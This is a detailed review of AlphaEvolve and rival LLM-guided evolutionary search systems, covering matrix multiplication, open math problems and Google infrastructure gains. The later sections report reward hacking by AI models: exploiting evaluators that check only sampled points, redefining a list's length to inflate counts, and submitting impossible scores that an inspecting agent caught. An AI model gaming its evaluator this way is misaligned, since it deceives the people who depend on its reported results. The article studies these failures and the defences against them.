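With the row (1, 2) and the column (5, 7), this is 8 × 7 − 2 − 35 = 19, which is correct. The formula uses three products, but a₁a₂ depends only on the row and b₁b₂ only on the column, so the program can compute each once and reuse it. For 4×4 matrices, this takes 8 products for the rows, 8 for the columns and 2 for each of the 16 entries in the result, or 48 in total.

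Winograd's method can't be used recursively because expanding the bracketed product in the identity gives b₂a₂ where the answer needs a₂b₂, and for matrices these generally differ. The same restriction applies to Waksman's method from 1970, which needs 46 multiplications for 4×4 matrices and requires division by 2. Rosowski's *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (2019) removed the division. Its method multiplies an l×n matrix by an n×m matrix, with n even, using n(lm + l + m − 1)/2 multiplications, which is also 46 in the 4×4 case.

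This objection applies more to the publicity than to the result. A footnote in DeepMind's paper acknowledges that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications exist but says they can't be applied recursively. *Matrix multiplication update* (2022), a blog post about AlphaTensor, had already discussed the gap between Winograd's 48 multiplications and the 49 of recursive schemes.

Kaporin's paper is a more serious challenge to DeepMind's claim of priority. The journal accepted the paper in May 2024, a year before AlphaEvolve was announced. In it, Kaporin announces a scheme for 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications that uses complex numbers and does work recursively. He also announces a 32-multiplication scheme for 2×4 by 4×5 matrices, another of the 14 results that DeepMind listed as new. Kaporin, a researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, used no machine learning. He required the scheme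 to stay the same under certain changes of coordinates, which greatly reduced the number of unknowns, then solved for the rest numerically from many starting points. As with AlphaTensor and AlphaDev, a specialised search without a neural network had produced similar results.

The two 48-multiplication schemes are different algorithms. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, prove that no change of coordinates can remove the complex numbers from Kaporin's scheme. One can remove them from AlphaEvolve's, so a change of coordinates can't turn either scheme into the other. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* still credits AlphaEvolve with the first scheme of this kind over the complex numbers. Given the dates, Kaporin probably deserves that credit, although AlphaEvolve's scheme is more useful.

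### Removing the complex numbers

Davis objected that the new scheme might be worse than Strassen's for real matrices. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so the scheme would need between 50 and 144 real multiplications, depending on how many of its 48 products were complex.

Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) answered that objection within a few weeks. Their June 2025 paper, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, gives a change of coordinates that turns AlphaEvolve's scheme into one with only rational coefficients. The scheme's symmetries divide its 48 terms into a family of 16 and a family of 32, and can turn any term into any other in the same family. They therefore only needed to find coordinates in which the symmetries and one term from each family contained only rational numbers, since this made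 every other term rational too.

The rational version still needs division by 2, so it doesn't work modulo 2, where 2 equals 0. Moran and colleagues prove that no change of coordinates can turn AlphaEvolve's scheme into one with whole-number coefficients. An unrelated scheme might still manage it. These are the conditions that the main methods need:

| Method for 4×4 matrices | Multiplications | Conditions | Usable on blocks |
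|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd (1968) | 48 | Order of factors doesn't matter | No |
| Strassen applied twice (1969) | 49 | None | Yes |
| Waksman (1970) | 46 | Order doesn't matter; division by 2 | No |
| Rosowski | 46 | Order doesn't matter | No |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | 47 | Arithmetic modulo 2 | Yes |
| Kaporin | 48 | Complex numbers | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 48 | Complex numbers; division by 2 | Yes |
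| Dumas and colleagues | 48 | Division by 2 | Yes |

The scheme is unlikely to speed up ordinary software. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* counts 1,264 additions in AlphaEvolve's version before any simplification, against 318 for Strassen's algorithm applied twice, which programmers can reduce to 132. It adds that the standard method is usually faster in practice because it uses memory efficiently. Dumas and colleagues reduced the additions by reusing intermediate sums, which lowered the total number of operations for n×n matrices to about 10.8 · n^2.7925, and to about 7 · n^2.7925 with a further change of representation. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) later addressed accuracy.

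### Fifty open problems

DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, most of them suggested by outside mathematicians. The goal in each is to find an object, such as a tight packing of shapes, that is as good as possible by some numerical measure. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved it in about 20%.

As with matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve usually evolved search programs. Each program received the best object found so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Programs that made big improvements to a poor object tended to work best early in a run, and those that made fine adjustments worked best later. A series of programs often produced the final object.

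| Problem | Goal | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | Higher | 592 | 593 |
| An autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.5098 | 1.5053 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | Lower | 0.380926 | 0.380924 |
| Edge of a hexagon packed with smaller hexagons | Lower | 4.000 | 3.942 |

In the autocorrelation problem, two numbers are drawn independently from the same distribution on an interval of length ½ and added. The goal is to choose the distribution so that the probability density of the sum has the lowest possible peak. A uniform distribution gives a peak of 2. A more complicated distribution gives π/2, or about 1.571, which mathematicians once conjectured to be the best possible. Numerical searches had lowered the peak to about 1.510 before AlphaEvolve reached 1.505. The true minimum is known only to be at least 1.28.

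Davis wasn't sure how much such improvements matter. The known upper bound for the 11-dimensional sphere problem is 868, so raising the lower bound from 592 to 593 barely narrows the range. Davis found earlier work on the problem more interesting because it developed general methods, such as the study of geometric symmetries. Davis also criticised DeepMind for publishing only the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve had set records. Readers couldn't tell how reliable the system was without the other problems and an account of the time and computing used.

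### The November 2025 study with Terence Tao

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in November 2025, gives a much fuller account. Its four authors include Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles. The paper describes experiments on 67 problems, including those where AlphaEvolve did badly. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of the problems and beat them on several.

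On average, preparing a problem took at most a few hours. For the autocorrelation problem, many runs with a cheap model beat the earlier record for a few dollars in model fees. Georgiev and colleagues think that experts using traditional methods could have matched some of the individual results, but they consider it new to be able to work through dozens of problems without an expert building special software for each.

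They also tried a more ambitious approach, called generalizer mode, in which AlphaEvolve had to write a program that works for every size rather than find the best object of one size. The evaluator tested each program on many sizes. A successful program amounts to a general construction that mathematicians can study and try to prove correct.

The best example concerns Kakeya sets in a grid of points with three coordinates, each from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime and arithmetic is modulo p. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the goal is to make it as small as possible. For primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points, or 53 of the grid's 125 points when p is 5. The two leading terms were already known, so AlphaEvolve improved only the smaller remaining terms.

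Two other AI systems then helped verify the construction. Deep Think, a version of Gemini built for long reasoning, derived the formula for the size and proved it. AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for formal proofs, then formalised the proof in Lean, which was possible only because the proof was elementary. In four dimensions, Deep Think's argument involved elliptic curves, which are more advanced, and AlphaProof could not formalise it, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional construction turned out to be very close to one in a published paper, although nobody had given AlphaEvolve that paper.

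People still contributed a lot to related problems, such as constructing Nikodym sets. In a Nikodym set, every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional construction used surfaces so complicated that Deep Think struggled to analyse them. The mathematicians replaced these surfaces with simpler ones and added a probabilistic argument. Their construction was better than both AlphaEvolve's and the best previously known, and Tao wrote a separate paper about it.

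In two dimensions, AlphaEvolve matched a known result only after researchers gave it a hint. For a grid of q² points, where q is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew how to build a Nikodym set that leaves out about q^(3/2) points. Without the hint, AlphaEvolve found only sets that leave out far fewer, on the order of q log q. When the researchers told it that q^(3/2) was possible, without saying how, it immediately got close and eventually found several such sets. Kauers had made a similar remark about using fewer than 49 multiplications in matrix multiplication. Researchers can't give such a hint for a problem whose answer nobody knows.

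AlphaEvolve tended to fail where the score didn't improve gradually. For example, Georgiev and colleagues looked for a way to arrange cylinders so that each touches all the others. Counting the touching cylinders would have given the search little guidance, so they scored the distances between cylinders instead, which led to faster and better results. AlphaEvolve also can't prove that no better object exists, so it usually helps with only one of the two bounds, upper or lower, on the best possible value.

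Some runs exploited mistakes in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. For example, if a function must be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks it only at a finite set of points, the search can find a function that is negative between them. The researchers had to redesign evaluators to prevent this.

The study partly answers Davis's question about how well AlphaEvolve works without special skill. Georgiev and colleagues report that they got better at prompting it with practice, and that experts in a problem's subject always got much better results than other users. Overall, they judge that it is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas when nobody has yet taken the time to look, but is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new insight. The matrix multiplication program is consistent with this judgement, since it combines mostly familiar numerical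 tricks.

### Scheduling jobs in Google's data centres

DeepMind's practical results with AlphaEvolve came from Google's own computing systems. DeepMind applied an early version to Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines across Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while its processors still have spare capacity, leaving that capacity stranded. Assigning the jobs is a version of the bin-packing problem that FunSearch had tackled, but with two kinds of space to fill, memory and processor capacity, instead of one.

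The evolved rule gives each available machine a score, and Borg generally favours the highest:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the job's processor requirement divided by the machine's free processor capacity, and m is the same ratio for memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 4 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 free cores and 8 free gigabytes scores −3, because c and m are both 0.5. A machine with 4 free cores and 40 free gigabytes scores −5.8. The job would take half of that machine's free cores but only a tenth of its free memory, and the last two terms of the formula penalise this imbalance.

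Novikov and colleagues developed the rule in a simulator based on past workloads and tested it on more recent ones that the search had not used. Google then deployed it everywhere, and it recovers a measured average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. By the time of the announcement, it had been in use for over a year. This measurement is stronger evidence than most of the benchmark results because it comes from the deployed system. DeepMind says the rule also outperformed a deep reinforcement learning approach.

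A mistake in this rule could have done little damage. Borg had already ruled out machines that couldn't run the job, so a bad score could only lead to a less efficient choice. Mistakes could also have done little damage in several of AlphaEvolve's other successes at Google.

### Gemini's training and attention code

Training Gemini involves very large matrix multiplications, which the software cuts into tiles that fit the chip's memory. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and many details of the hardware. Engineers had written a rule for choosing it, and AlphaEvolve evolved a better one by timing candidates on real TPUs. Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from actual use, optimised the rule on half of them and kept the other half for testing.

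The new rule made this piece of code 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the code accounted for only about a twentieth of that time. DeepMind also reports that the optimisation took days instead of several months of engineering work, though Novikov and colleagues wrote in its launch announcement that such work had taken weeks. AlphaEvolve thus slightly sped up the training of the model family it runs on. A 1% gain is valuable at Google's scale but too small to produce a rapid cycle of self-improvement.

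AlphaEvolve also edited the code for the attention mechanism in language models after a compiler had already optimised it. People rarely edit such code. For one widely used model running on GPUs, the attention routine became 32% faster, and the steps before and after it became 15% faster. Because the edits could introduce errors, the evaluator compared each version's output with the original's on random inputs. Experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every input.

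### A chip circuit

The chip result was more modest. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for Google's TPUs, and the chip's designers checked the change and included it in a forthcoming TPU. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that design software used later in the process independently found the same saving, so the edit may not have improved the finished chip. The result still shows that a language model can make a correct edit to a heavily optimised chip design.

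### Results reported in May 2026

A year after the launch, Novikov and colleagues described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, said that one of its circuits was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the chip. The announcement gives no measurements for this circuit. It is more specific about other systems:

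- AlphaEvolve found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory. This took two days, where earlier efforts had taken months.
- In Spanner, Google's database system, it reduced the amount of extra data written to storage by 20%.
- New compiler strategies reduced the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%.

The announcement also reports results in science and engineering. AlphaEvolve improved DeepConsensus, a Google model that corrects errors in DNA sequencing, reducing errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It raised a neural network's success rate at finding workable plans for power flows in electricity grids from 14% to over 88%. It also suggested quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones.

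Davis wrote in June 2025 that there was no evidence, and little reason to expect, that AlphaEvolve would be useful in science outside mathematics. The DNA result in particular counts against that prediction. In most of these cases, though, AlphaEvolve improved a program that scientists use and did not make a scientific discovery itself. The evidence is also weaker than for the 2025 results, because it comes from a company announcement that gives little detail about the comparisons behind its percentages.

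### The commercial service

Google began offering AlphaEvolve to businesses in December 2025 as a private preview on its cloud service. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, explain that customers apply for early access and supply a description of the problem, an evaluator and a working program to improve. Gemini Flash and Pro then propose changes in the same kind of cycle DeepMind uses.

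By May 2026, Novikov and colleagues could name several commercial users:

| Company | Use | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Klarna (payments) | Training a large transformer model | Twice the training speed, with better quality |
| FM Logistic | Planning routes | 10.4% more efficient, saving over 15,000 km a year |
| WPP (advertising) | Models of campaign data | 10% more accurate than manual optimisation |
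| Schrödinger (chemistry software) | Models of the forces between atoms | About four times faster in training and use |
| Substrate (chip manufacturing) | Simulating how light prints circuits | Several times faster |

Most of these customers used AlphaEvolve to improve machine-learning models or simulations, where speed and accuracy are easy to measure. Davis had objected to a headline that called the system "general-purpose", because it can work only on problems with an automatic score. The commercial service has the same limit. Its customers come from very different industries, but each had to provide a working program and a reliable way to measure improvement.

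## What the model, the search loop and the evaluator each contribute

AlphaEvolve combines a general language model, a search loop and an evaluator that people write for each problem. If the model contributes most to the discoveries, finding better algorithms will depend on more capable general models. If the loop or the evaluator matters more, scientists might get similar results with a small model that has much less general capability. DeepMind hasn't released AlphaEvolve's code, so most of the evidence comes from outsiders who built similar systems and changed one part at a time.

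### DeepMind's ablations

In an ablation, researchers switch off one component of a system to measure how much it contributes. Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on the search for matrix multiplication schemes and on the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one.

| Component removed | What the system did instead | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Gave the model the same starting program every time | Both |
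| Context | Left background on the problem out of the prompt | Both |
| Prompt evolution | Stopped rewriting its own instructions | Matrix multiplication |
| Full-file evolution | Let the model change only the function that measures error | Matrix multiplication |
| Strong models | Used a single small model | Matrix multiplication |

Every change made the results worse. Novikov and colleagues call each effect significant, but they show the effects only as curves of a combined score and give no numbers. The score averages over many targets, so readers can't convert it into, say, the number of multiplications saved.

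The version without evolution is also a weak baseline, because the model's prompts never include its earlier attempts. A much simpler loop that included a few of them might recover most of the lost performance. The claim that AlphaEvolve needs strong models is based on results from only one of the two tasks.

### Repeated sampling as a rival to evolution

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests two simpler loops. The first samples many programs independently from the model and keeps the best. The second works in rounds. In each round, the model is prompted for new programs with a random selection of earlier ones that ran without errors, whatever their scores. Neither loop has the core feature of evolutionary search, which is to favour high-scoring programs as parents.

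They compared these loops with Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve*, an open-source system of the same type as AlphaEvolve, on nine of the mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models, the same brief problem descriptions and $20 per problem. These are six of the results, with AlphaEvolve's for reference:

| Problem | Goal | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Samples in rounds |
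|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Points with no small triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| 26 circles in a square | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
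| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Across all nine problems, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and sampling in rounds did so on six. Sampling in rounds matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four, though AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so the small differences may be due to chance, but evolution clearly had no large advantage. Gideoni did part of the work as an intern at Sakana AI, and Risi works there, so they had little reason to make ShinkaEvolve look bad.

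The simple loops were also tested in three other areas. Sampling in rounds beat AIDE, a system built for machine-learning competitions, on six of ten such competitions. Both simple loops beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimisation problems from programming contests. The third task was to design a series of model calls for answering competition mathematics questions. Every automated search did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer, mainly because the searches picked designs that had scored well by luck in a small, noisy test.

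This doesn't contradict DeepMind's ablations, because the nine problems did not include matrix multiplication, and on the kissing number all the cheap methods fell far short of AlphaEvolve. Evolution may well matter more on these harder tasks.

Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, found something similar in biology, where the task was to find the short DNA patterns that proteins bind to. Smith's agent had to state a hypothesis, predict the result, write code, test it and compare the outcome with the prediction. Its program ran 11 times as fast as the standard tool and scored 0.842 against the tool's 0.803, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

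Smith then tested which parts of this routine mattered, following a plan registered in advance. Seven of the ten versions of the loop failed to beat repeated sampling from the same model with the same prompt. The full routine did worse than repeated sampling and used seven to eight times as many tokens, the units of text providers charge for. The best version gave the model only the problem, the interface and its last attempt.

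Such results make the model look more important. If sampling from a capable model works about as well as evolving its programs, the model must already be able to produce most of the useful ideas, and the search loop mainly selects among them.

### New structure early, tuning late

Final scores can't show whether a search found a new method or only better settings for an old one. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded every program from 121 runs of 100 iterations each. The runs used four open systems and five language models on six mathematical problems and ten contest problems.

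They then took programs from the middle of runs and tuned only their numerical constants. A language model identified the constants once, and a standard optimiser adjusted them using 24 evaluations. On the mathematical problems, 13 of 15 mid-run programs tuned this way equalled or beat the best program from their entire run. In one case, evolution finished with a score of 0.521, while tuning an earlier program reached 0.886.

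On these problems, the language model mainly contributed the structure it had found by the middle of the run. Many of its later edits did work that an ordinary optimiser can do with less compute. AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication program already partly divides the work this way. It gives ranges for settings such as the learning rate and the amount of noise, so the model doesn't have to guess exact values.

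The individual edits fit this account. Tuning constants was the most common type of edit, but changes to a program's overall design were more likely than other edits to raise the score, with odds about 1.5 times as high. The searches also wasted effort on repetition. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added to a program were identical to lines it had deleted from that program's ancestors.

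Breakthroughs were only partly luck. Pelleriti and colleagues reran the prompts behind 36 of them ten times each. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically achieved about three quarters of the original score.

### Choosing the problem's form

Gideoni and colleagues conclude that the search space (the set of solutions a formulation allows) matters far more than the search method. Their clearest evidence comes from the uncertainty inequality, a problem in Fourier analysis. AlphaEvolve and all the cheaper methods lowered the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem to make it easier to optimise and to allow a larger class of functions. With the new formulation, ShinkaEvolve and both simple loops reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly twenty times as large as the first. None of the systems could have rewritten the problem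 themselves, because each works with a fixed evaluator.

Advice in the prompt can also affect results. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for packing 26 circles suggests putting larger circles near the centre and using a standard numerical optimiser. The system reached its best known result in all three runs with this prompt, but in one of three with a bare description of the problem. The sample is tiny, but many published comparisons give competing systems different prompts, so some of the differences they report may come from the advice.

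In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues at DeepMind (2026) report that the company's experts spent many months learning which goals and scores led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. For kissing numbers, they found that asking for a time-limited search that improved the points and the search program together worked better than asking directly for a set of points. This work on specifying the problem may explain part of the gap between AlphaEvolve's 593 and the 438 that the simple loops reached from a brief description.

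DeepMind built this experience into an assistant that drafts the problem description, starting program and evaluator. It then gave the system to 11 outside mathematicians for three months. They ran more than 2,300 experiments, about 200 each. They usually began with short trials and corrected the goal before starting a run of several days.

One mathematician using AlphaEvolve wanted to cut every edge of a geometric figure with as few hyperplanes (the higher-dimensional equivalent of planes) as possible. Counting hyperplanes didn't measure how close a failed attempt was to succeeding. The mathematician asked about partial credit and proposed basing it on the number of edges cut, but warned that cutting 99% of them is a very different problem from cutting them all. The AlphaEvolve team suggested penalising missed edges heavily enough that complete solutions would still rank first. Choosing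 that score required understanding both the mathematics and how AlphaEvolve searches.

The participants published several papers from this work, and one participant said they would have made no real progress if they had needed to write the code. But all of them had direct access to AlphaEvolve's developers, so the study doesn't show how well mathematicians would do without that access.

### Programs that exploit the evaluator

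A poorly designed score can also reward the wrong thing. One of the mathematicians told Bäuerle and colleagues that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and redefined its length. If an evaluator counts objects by checking the length of a list, such a program can report any number. DeepMind added a second AI agent that looks for known loopholes before a run starts. It caught many, but new ones still appeared during the searches.

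More capable models may find more loopholes. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) introduces a harness called Vesper, in which a separate agent inspects each program for cheating. On the problem of packing 26 circles, the agent flagged 7.8% of the programs from OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex in one setting and 16.6% in another, but none from the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Without the inspections, the larger model's programs scored above ten billion, while valid solutions score less than 3.

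The inspecting agent ran on the smaller model and might have missed that model's own tricks. But when the researchers switched the inspections off, the smaller model still produced no impossible scores. The experiment covers one problem and two runs per setting, so the rates may differ on other tasks. It still suggests that a stronger model needs a more careful evaluator, which adds to the human work.

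Even without cheating, a program can score well because it happens to suit the visible test cases. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored contest programs on hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score improved but it lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests, while OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, gained 1,606.

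### Packing 26 circles

Many outside groups have tested their systems on a circle-packing problem from the AlphaEvolve paper. The task is to fit 26 circles of any size into a unit square without overlaps, making the sum of their radii as large as possible. A five-by-five grid of equal circles gives 2.5, and adding a small 26th circle in one of the gaps raises this to 2.54142. The record before AlphaEvolve was about 2.634.

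In *CODEEVOLVE*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) tested the open system CodeEvolve with commercial models and an open one, Qwen3-Coder-30B, which has 30 billion parameters and which anyone can download. The table gives the best scores, and the cost per run where the researchers report it.

| System | Language model | Cost | Sum of radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | Not disclosed | 2.63586 |
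| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini 2.5 models | $20 | 2.63598 |
| CodeEvolve | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | About $35 | 2.63597 |
| CodeEvolve | Qwen3-Coder-30B | About $6 | 2.63598 |
| OpenEvolve | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Not stated | 2.62450 |
| OpenEvolve | GPT-5.2-Codex | $245 | 2.54142 |
| OpenEvolve | GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | $27 | 2.48092 |
| Vesper | GPT-5.2-Codex | $391 | 2.63599 |
| Vesper | GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | $42 | 2.63598 |

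(CodeEvolve's costs are what it took to reach AlphaEvolve's level.)

Sakana AI announced its own record on this problem after only 150 samples, which Gideoni and colleagues estimate cost about $12. Several systems have since stopped at almost exactly the same total, which is probably very close to the best possible. Beating AlphaEvolve here takes an improvement of about 0.0001, so it is weak evidence that a system could match AlphaEvolve on other problems.

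The OpenEvolve project reports that its system matched the published result by generation 460, but two outside groups got lower scores with it. OpenEvolve's result with GPT-5.2-Codex equals the total for the simple grid with one extra circle to five decimal places, so the search probably never got beyond that arrangement.

Vesper surpassed AlphaEvolve using the same model and the same number of tokens as OpenEvolve. OpenEvolve asks the model for each program in a single call. Vesper instead starts a coding agent, which reads the files, runs the evaluator and fixes its mistakes before submitting a program. In one setting, Vesper produced 452 programs, compared with OpenEvolve's 1,510, but used more than three times as many tokens on each.

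In this test, the harness mattered much more than the model. The small model in Vesper easily beat the large one in OpenEvolve, at about a sixth of the cost. However, Vesper works by letting the model reason, test and debug for longer, so it relies on the model's general programming skills, which OpenEvolve mostly leaves unused. Giving agents a searchable record of past attempts brought no clear benefit.

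### Ten packing records for $28

Sander (2026), *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, reports the cheapest headline result, with fees of $27.72. Sander used a consumer PC and about 400 lines of Python to improve ten records for packing between 101 and 114 circles in a square. The model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest available. The maintainer of Packomania, an online database of such records, accepted all ten.

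In each round, the model received the current best program, its scores and a history of earlier ideas, then wrote a complete replacement. The loop did not maintain a population of programs. An independent checker verified every packing.

However, the starting program had beaten all ten records before the first call to the model. It was an ordinary numerical optimiser that tried many random starting positions. Across Sander's 12 test sizes, it raised the total by about 2.0 over the earlier records, and the language model's programs added another 0.59. On the two heavily studied sizes, 26 and 32 circles, the system did not set a record. The ten records were probably weak because few people had worked on those sizes.

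The language model still contributed, for example by starting from hexagonal patterns and moving badly placed circles into new gaps. Almost all of its improvement came in the first five rounds, which cost about $5. The other $23 added only 0.02, which fits the pattern of early structural gains that Pelleriti and colleagues found. Sander's system did much worse on mixed-integer programming, a broad class of optimisation problems, where 75% of its attempts to generate code failed.

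### Small models on other problems

CodeEvolve's results on other problems give a better idea of what an open model can achieve. AlphaEvolve's figures include improvements that DeepMind made after the 2025 launch.

| Problem | Goal | AlphaEvolve | CodeEvolve with Qwen3-Coder-30B | CodeEvolve with Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 circles in a square | Higher | 2.93794 | 2.93956 | 2.93950 |
| 21 circles in a rectangle | Higher | 2.36583 | 2.36339 | 2.36583 |
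| 11 hexagons in a hexagon | Lower | 3.93009 | 4.02786 | 3.93794 |
| 12 hexagons in a hexagon | Lower | 3.94191 | 4.01092 | 4.00001 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50316 | 1.51343 | 1.55438 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.96102 | 0.88110 | 0.87067 |

The open model did better than Gemini on the circles in a square and on both autocorrelation problems, but worse on the other three, so the larger, more expensive model did not always produce a better result. Both versions were well behind AlphaEvolve on the autocorrelation problems, and neither improved on the earlier record of 4.000 for 12 hexagons.

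The loop seems to matter more with a weaker model. Assumpção and colleagues ran CodeEvolve, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve with Qwen3-Coder-30B and matching budgets, and CodeEvolve found the best solution on six of nine problems. ShinkaEvolve's best result for 26 circles was 2.616, compared with 2.636 when it used Gemini 2.5. In CodeEvolve's ablations on 32 circles, which included repeated prompting without evolution and a basic evolutionary loop, only the full system surpassed AlphaEvolve. CodeEvolve's developers ran these tests themselves and may have set up their own system better than the others. But the difference from Gideoni and colleagues' findings makes sense, because their simple loops sampled from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

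Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used cheap and expensive models at different stages of a graph theory project, described in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*. They looked for grids of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible, but without ones at all nine crossings of any three rows and three columns. For a grid of 11 rows and 21 columns, OpenEvolve found a solution with 116 ones. Mathematicians had already proved that no valid grid of this size could have more, so this settled the exact value. The system settled two other values in the same way. Each grid size cost $15–30.

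Bhan and colleagues found that cheaper models could design a good basic program, but that getting close to the known limit took stronger ones. They didn't run a controlled comparison, and they introduced the stronger models after the cheaper ones had done the early work. The system failed to match three of the seven known values.

### Training a model on one problem

ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover update the language model's weights while working on a problem, using the evaluator's scores as rewards. This is a return to the reinforcement learning used in AlphaTensor and AlphaDev, but AlphaTensor's network had to learn about tensors from scratch, whereas these systems start with a model that can already program.

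ThetaEvolve's results suggest that this training can make up for a small model. According to figures that Assumpção and colleagues collected, ThetaEvolve used a version of Qwen3 with only 8 billion parameters and reached 1.50313 on the first autocorrelation inequality, slightly better than AlphaEvolve. It reached 0.94690 on the second, where CodeEvolve reached only 0.88110 with a larger model that did not have this training, and 2.63598 on packing 26 circles. The comparison is not controlled, because the systems had different budgets. Training also adds to the cost, and Assumpção and colleagues could not afford the computing infrastructure to run ThetaEvolve.

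Small open models are therefore good enough for some problems, mainly those with a fast, exact evaluator and solutions that a short program can find with standard numerical methods. Circle packing is the best example. On the autocorrelation inequalities, the small model that came close to AlphaEvolve had extra training on the problem. The open comparisons didn't include matrix multiplication, so the only direct test there is DeepMind's ablation, in which a small model did worse. Even the small models are general models, so discovery with them still requires some general capability, though less than with a large model.

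## Matrix multiplication after AlphaEvolve (2025–2026)

Researchers have now used three kinds of system on matrix multiplication: specialised searches such as AlphaTensor and flip graphs, a language model inside a scored search, and a model that writes proofs. For small matrices, the aim is an explicit scheme with fewer multiplications, and specialised search has remained competitive. For the exponent ω, the aim is a theorem about growth in the limit. AlphaEvolve helped to lower the upper bound on ω by less than 0.0002 in August 2026. Less than two months later, a proof-writing model at OpenAI lowered it by a further 0.12.

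### Small sizes

After AlphaEvolve's results of May 2025, other methods still held some of the records for small matrices. The 5×5 record it equalled and the 6×6 record it missed both came from Moosbauer and Poole, who used a flip-graph search limited to symmetric schemes. Flip-graph walks may suit larger sizes better because they need little memory.

None of these schemes improves the upper bound on ω. Even Smirnov's scheme, with an exponent of 2.774, is far above the bound of 2.522 that mathematicians had reached by 1981. They lowered the bound that far by no longer looking for a good scheme of any particular small size.

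### The laser method

Alman and Vassilevska Williams explain in *A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication* that fast algorithms since the 1980s have relied on two things. The first is an intermediate tensor, a calculation other than matrix multiplication that takes unusually few operations. The second is a proof that many copies of this calculation together can do a lot of matrix multiplication.

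Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, illustrates the approach with Strassen's own example from the 1980s. The inputs are two lists, x₀ to x_q and y₀ to y_q, and the outputs are the q sums x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀. Computing these directly takes 2q multiplications. But for a small number λ,

(x₀ + λxᵢ)(y₀ + λyᵢ) = x₀y₀ + λ(x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀) + λ²xᵢyᵢ

Subtracting x₀y₀ and dividing by λ leaves the required sum plus a small error, λxᵢyᵢ. All q sums share the product x₀y₀, so q + 1 multiplications are enough. With x₀ = 2, x₁ = 5, y₀ = 3, y₁ = 7 and λ = 0.01, the product (x₀ + λx₁)(y₀ + λy₁) is 2.05 × 3.07 = 6.2935. The method gives 29.35 instead of the true sum, 29, and a smaller λ reduces the error. Approximate identities like this are good enough for bounding ω.

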